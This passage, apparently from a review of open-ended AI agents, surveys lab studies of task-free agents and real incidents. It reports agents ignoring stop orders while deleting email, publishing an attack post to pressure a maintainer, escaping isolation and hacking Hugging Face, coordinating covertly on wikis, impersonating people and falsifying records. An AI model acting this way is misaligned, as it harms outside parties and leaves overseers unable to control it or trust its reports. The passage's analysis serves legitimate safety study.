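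In a shorter run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1. The filter may have rejected so few because it was lenient, or because the proposer, which was also told to suggest interesting tasks, produced few that deserved rejection. People would have to rate the same tasks to settle this. The researchers did ask 50 people about the success check, and their judgements agreed with it 72.7% of the time.

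Another measure of progress was the number of solved tasks that a language model rated as interesting. This number rose throughout the runs. But a language model had already selected tasks on the same basis, so both judgments may be wrong in the same ways.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it regularly with human feedback. Even a perfect model wouldn't be a safety filter, because it selects tasks that are novel, surprising and worthwhile. A person might well find it interesting to see what happens when a robot puts solvent beside a heater.

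### Agents told to do what they want

Newer language models can choose goals without an archive or a special training loop, so researchers can give them no task and watch what they do. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The model could store and search notes and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. At the end of each cycle, it wrote itself a note for the next. Nothing filtered its goals, and it judged its own success.

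Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The agent set itself a project and worked on it in seven runs, ran experiments on its own thinking in four, and theorised about its own nature in the other seven.

| Model | Built projects | Studied its own cognition | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
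| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 reviewed from memory how ants find food and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code itself and found four bugs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It then decided to predict only the type of action it would take. This was a single failed prediction, but it shows that an agent's announcement of what it will do next isn't always reliable, even when the agent has good reason to try to be right.

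GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. Across all six models, the three patterns occurred in 7, 4 and 7 of the 18 runs. If patterns were assigned to runs at random in those proportions, a given model would follow the same pattern in all three runs about 13% of the time, and at least three of the six models would do so about 3% of the time. The consistency is therefore probably real, although Szeider derived the patterns from the same runs that he sorted. A stricter test would fix the patterns first and then sort new runs.

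Some of the consistency may come from Szeider running every model at a low temperature, which reduces randomness in word choice and so tends to make repeated runs from the same prompt similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at temperature zero and still followed a different pattern each time.

The result counts against the idea that an agent free to choose its goals will choose unpredictably. But it concerns only the type of activity, and designers who care about safety need to know the specific goal. GPT-5 built projects in every run, but one was a series of designed artefacts and another was a personal system for managing knowledge. An agent that designs an ant simulation and one that designs a computer virus would both count as building projects.

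The prompt also influenced what the agents chose. It told each agent that it was "task-free", was "designed for continuous exploration" and existed in cycles, keeping its memories from one to the next. This description made the agent's own nature an obvious topic. The operator influenced the agents somewhat too. When Claude Opus 4.1 connected its situation to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, the operator challenged the link, and the agent turned to more scientific approaches.

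None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that can only write notes and messages has few ways to do harm. Szeider acknowledges that the restrictions limited what the agents could do and that ten cycles may be too few to show how behaviour develops.

### Repetition and coverage

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent that could do more, because it could run code and change files. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking square numbers. Most of these are predictable programming exercises. The agent completed them well, but its weakness was in choosing tasks.

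The agent often chose the same task again because it hadn't recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result without the task. It repeated itself less when instructed to store the task, action and outcome together. It didn't explore its files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It could answer questions about the agent described in those files but didn't recognise itself as that agent.

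The agent's most important safety failure was that it didn't retain corrections. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice sensibly but didn't store the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. A user who told such an agent to stop pursuing some kind of goal might have to repeat the instruction in every run.

These observations come without counts, and the agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Look Before You Leap* that stronger models explore much more widely. They put agents in three text-based worlds without a task and told them to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. They had already listed the places, objects and possible actions a good explorer should discover, and they measured the share of the list each agent covered.

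On average, Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the list, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. The weaker models often stopped early or looped. The repetitive choices that Nachkov and colleagues saw may therefore have come more from using a weak model than from letting an agent choose its own goals.

Training on assigned tasks narrowed exploration. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only finishing tasks, coverage fell to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. Training agents only on assigned tasks may make their behaviour more predictable when no task is set, but in these cases it was predictable because the agents explored less.

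However, coverage doesn't measure novelty. An agent would get no credit for finding an unlisted use for an object, and it could score 100% without doing anything the researchers hadn't expected. Ye and colleagues also trained agents with coverage as the reward. The agents explored better, but they were rewarded for finding what was on the designers' list.

### Counting new kinds of goal and harmful goals

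Researchers can easily count the goals that are missing from a list, because they need only the list to do so. The totals depend heavily on the counting method, as with the 9,000 descriptions from LMA3, but agents can clearly produce many such goals.

These experiments measure the variety of an agent's goals, not how many are of a new kind. Colas and colleagues counted how many different verbs began LMA3's goals. Faldor and colleagues plotted task descriptions on a map, divided it into squares and counted how many squares contained a task. Both counts can rise even when researchers expected all the goals. For example, a kitchen robot that chopped, diced, fried and grilled would score well on verbs even if its designers had expected every one of them. To count goals of a new kind, researchers would need to write down the kinds they expect before the agent starts, and then have someone else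 sort its goals.

Harm is harder to count because it depends on where the agent acts. A password generator is harmless on a researcher's laptop, and "waste food" harms nobody in a text-only kitchen. The main results of these experiments measure success, variety or coverage. Szeider's list of things that no agent did is the closest they come to a count of worrying behaviour, but 18 runs are too few to rule out much. Even if agents asked for more capabilities in 15% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such request in 18. As with the five-object robot's sequences of goals, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a harmful goal to put the rate of such goals below 0.1%. They would also need an environment where the agent could do harm and a judge that could recognise it.

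## Observed behaviour of agents running outside the laboratory

An agent with an email account and an internet connection can do harm that an agent in a simulated kitchen cannot. By 2026 many people and companies were running such agents, and some of the agents did real damage. Whether a bounded goal space would have helped depends on the cause. It protects only against harmful ends that the agent invents itself, and not against an agent that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody foresaw, as the arguments about instrumental subgoals predict, or one that loses an instruction that would have held it back.

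### Six agents without a task

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and assigned them no task. The agents kept long-term memories, used software tools, talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord, and posted publicly on X. Every call to a language model cost money from a fixed budget, and an agent that spent its whole budget counted as dead.

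The agents took up different projects. One called sami wrote a blog, essays and a small game. Another, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv turned models of artificial life into animations made of text characters. The agents also built a system for vouching for one another as continuing agents, and a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agreed that that agent's host computer had failed.

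The agents changed their strategies for surviving as earlier ones failed. At first they posted in bulk, which drew little response apart from a complaint that the posts were "slop". They then focused on writing that only they could produce, posting it on platforms that suited it better, and building relationships. They also became warier of strangers after one agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents then kept a note of how far they trusted each contact.

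No agent earned enough to support itself before the $600 starting balance ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought sami's collected essays for $5, the first money an agent had earned on its own. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents asked for.

When OpenLife's agents saved money and planned for copies of themselves, they were pursuing a goal the researchers had given them, which was to stay alive. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools. Its default instructions describe the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and forbid it to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April Masumori and colleagues deleted this clause and described the agents instead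 as "artificial life, living in the real world". They had also made each agent's existence depend on its budget.

Spontaneous activity rose steeply after the change. But a message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply would count, and a timer woke the agents regularly whether or not they had anything to do. Masumori and colleagues also changed several other things during the run, and acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from behaviour their new wording encouraged. They did not hide the artificial-life experiment from the agents taking part in it.

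The music and the websites are better examples of invented goals, because nobody asked for them. (sami built its game largely because a stranger on a forum suggested one.) They are familiar kinds of project, similar to ones that some agents chose in Szeider's short laboratory runs. Masumori and colleagues also found that the agents were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems whose solution would help them survive.

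None of the six agents was observed trying to seize resources or escape containment. This is weak evidence of safety, because there were so few agents and people watched them and could halt any of them.

### Assistants that forgot or rewrote their instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting her email in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she told it three times to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation.

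Yue wrote that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and hadn't fully worked out what went wrong. Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after she told it to stop.

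The problem also occurs outside OpenClaw. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI changed a model's training after finding that the model retained instructions less reliably in long runs. This is a second-hand account of a vendor's own finding, but it fits what Yue described. A list of permitted goals wouldn't have helped her, because any such list for an office assistant would include sorting email.

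OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own instructions. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, these are plain text files that the agent can read, edit and extend, and the software inserts them into the model's prompt whenever the agent wakes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents could change any file in their workspaces, including the operating instructions. In OpenLife, the agent sami rewrote the file that describes who it is, after waking every five minutes had used up most of its daily budget. The new version opened with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". If designers write a limit on goals into such a file, the agent can change or remove it.

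Instructions that an AI agent edited itself may have contributed to its public attack on a software maintainer. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a post attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help.

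The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator said he couldn't tell which version of the model had added or altered some of the wording. He had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assumed the instructions had gradually changed there. If he is right, the agent's character came partly from other agents. But this is a guess by an anonymous person with an obvious reason to shift the blame.

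Posts on a network like Moltbook are poor evidence that agents invent goals, because a reader can't tell whether an agent chose its subject or a person prompted it. The OpenLife agents had the same problem, and built their vouching system partly to tell autonomous agents from people passing off a model's output as an agent's.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident involved agents with very specific tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave each other messages on an internal service and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging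 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

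The behaviour seems to have started with impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest tended to try the riskiest things.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need of the answers. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that the grader would also check how they got the flag. To satisfy that check, they attacked another company in search of information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make the check. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find the agents stealing answer keys.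 The attack is roughly what one would fear from the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others declined, and one of these wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" in its reasoning after reading the board.

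Some agents stopped working on the tasks OpenAI had given them and gathered access and information for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. A few pressed other agents to take part when those agents were close to running out of budget.

This is the closest the incident came to an invented goal, since no person had asked any agent to serve a collective. But it grew out of an assigned goal. The agents were trying to pass, cooperation helped them, and some kept cooperating after it had served its purpose. Arike and colleagues saw the same kind of drift from subgoals in their experiments. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a habit carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries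 that such channels make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own, and this incident gives that some support.

Each agent already had only one assigned goal, but other limits would probably have helped. In a test designed after the incident, models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it hadn't switched on for these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

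### Wikis and government websites

In September 2026 four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, revealed an earlier episode, which Willison (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. OpenAI's agents were working on a test of web research when they discovered that they could edit public wikis, and they spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to help one another with the test. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed the incident and that the agents' environment was meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages.

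Later that month OpenAI disclosed that agents had got into Australian and American government databases. The details here come second-hand from *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report that the agents had to collect fairly mundane data and used hacking techniques when websites did not provide it. It also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research, and that models often turn to government sites because they treat them as authoritative.

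### The British evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case observed, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

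According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

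*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simpler accident, which OpenAI learned of at about the same time. Irregular, a security company, ran a test whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and one model broke into the real site. The model seems to have mistaken the site for part of the test.

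### Ends, means and lost instructions

| Case | What people asked for | How it went wrong | Best account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLife: staying alive | Survival on a budget | It didn't; designers supplied the end | The researchers |
| OpenLife: music, websites | Nothing specific | It didn't; agents invented harmless ends | The researchers |
| OpenLife: the emailed key | Survival on a budget | Unforeseen means | The researchers |
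| Yue's inbox | Suggestions for what to delete | Lost instruction | Yue herself |
| MJ Rathbun's post | Code for open-source projects | Unforeseen means, perhaps after changes to its instructions | The target; an anonymous operator |
| Hugging Face | A flag, obtained by one route | Unforeseen means, which became ends for some agents | OpenAI and METR |
| Public wikis | Answers to research questions | Unforeseen means | Outside researchers, through the press |
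| Government websites | Public information | Unforeseen means | Press reports |
| AISI's challenge | A flag from a simulated network | Unforeseen means | AISI |
| Irregular's test | An attack on a fictional site | Expected means, wrong target | OpenAI, relaying Irregular |

Every serious case on this list began with a goal that people had assigned. Australia's cyber-security agency takes a similar view of an incident it discussed in August, connecting it with *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). A bounded goal space would have prevented none of the serious cases, because the assigned goals would all have been permitted.

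The table doesn't show that invented goals are safer than assigned ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym alone, while OpenLife had six. The agents with assigned tasks also had stronger incentives and, in several cases, instructions to hack something. The results might look very different if companies ran tens of thousands of capable agents with no task and the same access.

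Getting another company's passwords was a means to an end, but it was also a goal in the ordinary sense, and the agents set it for themselves. A designer could try to limit subgoals as well as final goals, which would have ruled this one out. But a language-model agent forms new subgoals in plain language at almost every step, so a list of permitted subgoals would be close to a list of permitted actions, and designers can already restrict actions through the agent's tools and network access.

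The behaviour was only partly unforeseen. OpenAI points out that agents have been gaming their scoring rules for at least a decade, but the people running these tests were surprised by how far the agents went. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what it found.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Higgins objects to the word "rogue" because it implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He argues that OpenAI could have told its agents not to hack and apparently didn't, so the company is to blame. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related point about the British evaluation in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026): "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Glyn Moody at Techdirt dislikes "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person.

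The reply that nobody restricted these agents is wrong as a general claim. METR found that the ExploitGym instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. The reply is more accurate for the British evaluation. The prompt there named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this. For the government websites, Higgins infers the lack of a restriction partly from the wording of a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which is weak evidence either way.

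Higgins and Mitchell have a stronger case if "rogue" means having an agenda of one's own, because these agents were mostly trying to pass tests that people had set them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is not reassured by this. He told Stokel-Walker that agents from several developers keep choosing methods their operators haven't authorised, although the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. Those unauthorised methods should probably worry an overseer who relies on limiting goals more than a few agents with strange goals would.

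### What incidents can't measure

Incident reports rarely include a *denominator*, the number of agents that could have misbehaved. Higgins cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", some of them from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether the rate is high or very low.

The share of agents that misbehave can be misleading even when the total number of agents is known. The 1,200 agents on the ExploitGym message board were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched, partly because few agents found the board. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, but these agents were already cheating together. Neither percentage can be used as the probability that an agent doing office work would attack another company.

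AISI's figures look more like experimental results, but the percentages can't be treated as rates for each model. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. Some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run made others more likely.

The number of known incidents also depends on what companies report, and on who looks for incidents and how hard. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders uncovered the wiki episode, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports in *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* that six groups of investigators then found more than ten other sites the agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers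 finding still more.

METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. Those dates excluded the earlier episodes in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. The agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of their records, although all the examples METR found were small tests.

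The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

Classifying an agent's behaviour depends on knowing its instructions, which are often the hardest thing to establish. Press accounts describe the wiki agents as "restricted" from posting. The agents disobeyed if their instructions forbade it, but if OpenAI had only meant the software to block posting, the agents used a gap in the software that nobody had told them to avoid.

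## Whether people can foresee and judge the goals and results

Testers at OpenAI and AISI knew that agents look for shortcuts, but were still surprised by what the agents did. After reading the records, they had little trouble seeing that an attack on another company was wrong. Foreseeing what an agent will do and judging it afterwards are different abilities, and the claim that designers can neither foresee nor evaluate an agent's invented goals is true only if designers lack both.

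### Novel but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give an exact definition of a system that keeps surprising people. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be goals, programs or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far wrong the prediction is, and E stands for the average over chance. The system is *novel* to this observer if

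for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops watching at any point, there is always something further ahead that they would predict even worse. The system is *learnable* if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Seeing more of the sequence then always helps the observer predict what comes later. A system is *open-ended* for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

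A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned the odds, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If someone keeps switching the set to new and unrelated kinds of noise, the observer keeps seeing something new but learns nothing that helps predict the next channel. The five-object robot is like the television with one kind of static if it picks at random from its 768 permitted arrangements. Its overseer never knows which arrangement will come next, but none of them is a new kind of goal.

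The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien expert finds nothing new in them. The observer's memory also matters. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, even after reading many earlier articles.

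An agent can keep surprising people for weeks even when designers fixed its goal space in advance. For example, an agent called AdA trained on 25 billion task variants in a successor to XLand, and its new abilities began to level off only after about a month.

The definition leaves open how much an overseer gains by watching. Each of the three loss formulas below satisfies both conditions.

| Loss ℓ(t, T) | Predicting the 11th product after seeing 10 | Predicting the 101st after seeing 100 | Predicting the 101st after seeing only 10 |
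|---|---|---|---|
| (T − t)/t | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| T − t | 1 | 1 | 91 |
| T² − t² | 21 | 201 | 10,101 |

An overseer who stops watching after ten products predicts later ones badly in every row. One who keeps watching gets better at predicting the next product in the first row, gets neither better nor worse in the second, and gets steadily worse in the third. Learnability gives overseers a good reason to continue watching, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep up.

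Hughes and colleagues recognise that people may lose the ability to oversee a system as its products become more complex. They point out that the system would then no longer be learnable for people, and so no longer open-ended for them. They therefore argue that helping people understand the products is part of making such a system useful. But a system can keep running after people can no longer oversee it, even if it no longer meets the definition of open-ended.

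Overseers who predict a system well can also miss something important. Researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat copies of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Hughes and colleagues use this example to show that a system can be novel and learnable without exploring everything that matters. An overseer who had learned a lot from the program's games could still have missed this weakness.

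### When a safety check stops applying

The earlier argument that a safety check can expire extends this definition to include harm. Sheth and colleagues compare the risk of one product with that of a later one, and define the risk of a product A as Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ], where h(A) is the harm A does and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t.

The definition of open-endedness doesn't determine h. A program that wrote ever more surprising tunes could be novel and learnable forever without doing harm. The five-object robot isn't open-ended, but if its designer hadn't deleted any arrangements, it could still fail the check by making a harmless arrangement one day and putting the solvent beside the heater the next.

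The formula also seems to leave out the most worrying case, in which the overseer expects little harm from the later product and is wrong. Both risks depend on Mₜ, so the formula describes an overseer who already expects the later product to be too harmful and could refuse to continue. Sheth and colleagues' own example is closer to the omitted case. In it, a system makes a series of scientific discoveries, and nobody can tell at the start whether a later one will help someone make a biological weapon.

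Novelty makes such mistakes more likely only if unfamiliar products are sometimes harmful. Suppose goals of familiar kinds are safe and 1% of goals of unfamiliar kinds are harmful. If one new goal in a hundred is unfamiliar, one in 10,000 is harmful. If half are unfamiliar, one in 200 is harmful. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that their argument about expiring alignment checks doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs some measure of fit with human values.

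Because the products are learnable, overseers could check each one when it appears, using everything they have learned so far, but this would take a lot of work. The kitchen agent LMA3 collected about 9,000 goal descriptions in one run, and reading them at one a minute would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Sheth and colleagues worry that open-ended systems could produce new things faster than society can interpret them.

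It may also be hard to find out afterwards where a bad goal came from. Small differences early in a run can grow, so running the system again may not produce the same goal. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this by running a system for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. If the copies end up very different, an overseer can learn little about the next run from studying one. In Szeider's repeated runs, models often returned to the same type of activity with a different project. Such a test might find something similar, although Szeider's runs weren't copies of this kind.

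### Three levels of incentive

Designers of open-ended systems influence goals only indirectly, which makes the results harder to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels: the *ideal objective* (what the experimenter wants, normally including not hurting anyone), the *explicit incentives* built into the system, and the *agent incentives* that emerge. Things can go wrong between these levels.

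In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective fairly directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. The designer of the five-object robot might want it to learn useful skills without breaking anything, and reward it for every arrangement it hasn't made before. The robot might then learn to seek any change in the camera picture, including one made by knocking over the solvent.

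An overseer could find the gap between the first two levels by reading the reward, which leaves out breakages. The gap between the reward and what the robot has learned to seek isn't written down anywhere, so finding it takes experiments like the one in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between explicit incentives and an agent's own incentives can be good. For the sake of argument, they treat evolution as a search whose ideal objective was beneficial intelligence but whose explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. It produced people who could reason, and people used that ability to question their desires and to pursue love, justice and creativity. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would have discarded these as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because people departed from the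 incentives that produced them.

This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to keep strictly to their incentives, because faithfully pursuing a flawed incentive can be disastrous. But it offers designers limited reassurance, because the people who approve of humanity's departure from the goal of reproduction are the ones who departed from it. A designer who had wanted only reproduction would regard birth control as a failure. Some departures are also bad by people's own standards. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, although hunger once helped people survive.

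A departure from the explicit incentives is good if it brings the agent closer to the ideal objective. An overseer can allow good departures and stop bad ones only by judging the agent's actions against that objective, and can't use the explicit incentives to make that judgement.

People have sometimes managed to reshape the products of an open-ended process they didn't design. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of breeders who tamed foxes in only 30 generations. They also describe the release of cane toads in Australia, which caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem the toads were meant to solve. The breeders could see how tame each fox was before choosing which ones to breed, whereas nobody could recall the toads after their release. Poor foresight seems to matter much less if people can judge each result and reverse a mistake.

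### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues go further, claiming that open-ended AI faces a trade-off between how fast it produces things, how original they are, and how safe it is, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call the trade-off structural but don't prove it.

When review time is fixed, a designer has to weigh the number and variety of a robot's goals against the risk from unchecked ones. Suppose a robot proposes 100 goals an hour and a reviewer needs a minute to check each one. The reviewer can check 60, so 40 go through unchecked. The designer could slow the robot to 60 goals an hour, make its goals so similar that each takes only 36 seconds to check, or accept the risk from the 40 unchecked goals.

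If the designer hired a second reviewer, the robot could propose 110 goals an hour and the reviewers could spend 65 seconds on each, which leaves time for slightly less familiar goals. No goal would go unchecked. Speed, novelty and safety would all improve, so improving two of them doesn't necessarily make the third worse.

The caption to the trade-off diagram makes the weaker claim that a designer can't maximise all three at once. This is more plausible, because an agent running at top speed leaves no time for checks, but it holds only if safety comes from checks. A program that can only write tunes could be as fast and original as its hardware allows and still need almost no checking to be safe.

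Sheth and colleagues support the claim with one example, the growth of OpenClaw. The software reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, and its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures show that a fast-growing system had security problems, but showing a trade-off would require a comparison with a similar system that grew more slowly or offered less variety.

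### How well experts judge proposals

Choosing between research proposals is quite like reviewing the goals that an agent invents, because a proposal is a goal in plain language that nobody has pursued yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models choose between AI safety research proposals, and also measured how far human experts agree.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

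| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons (18%).

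For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, so they overstate how often experts would agree on unselected proposals from an agent.

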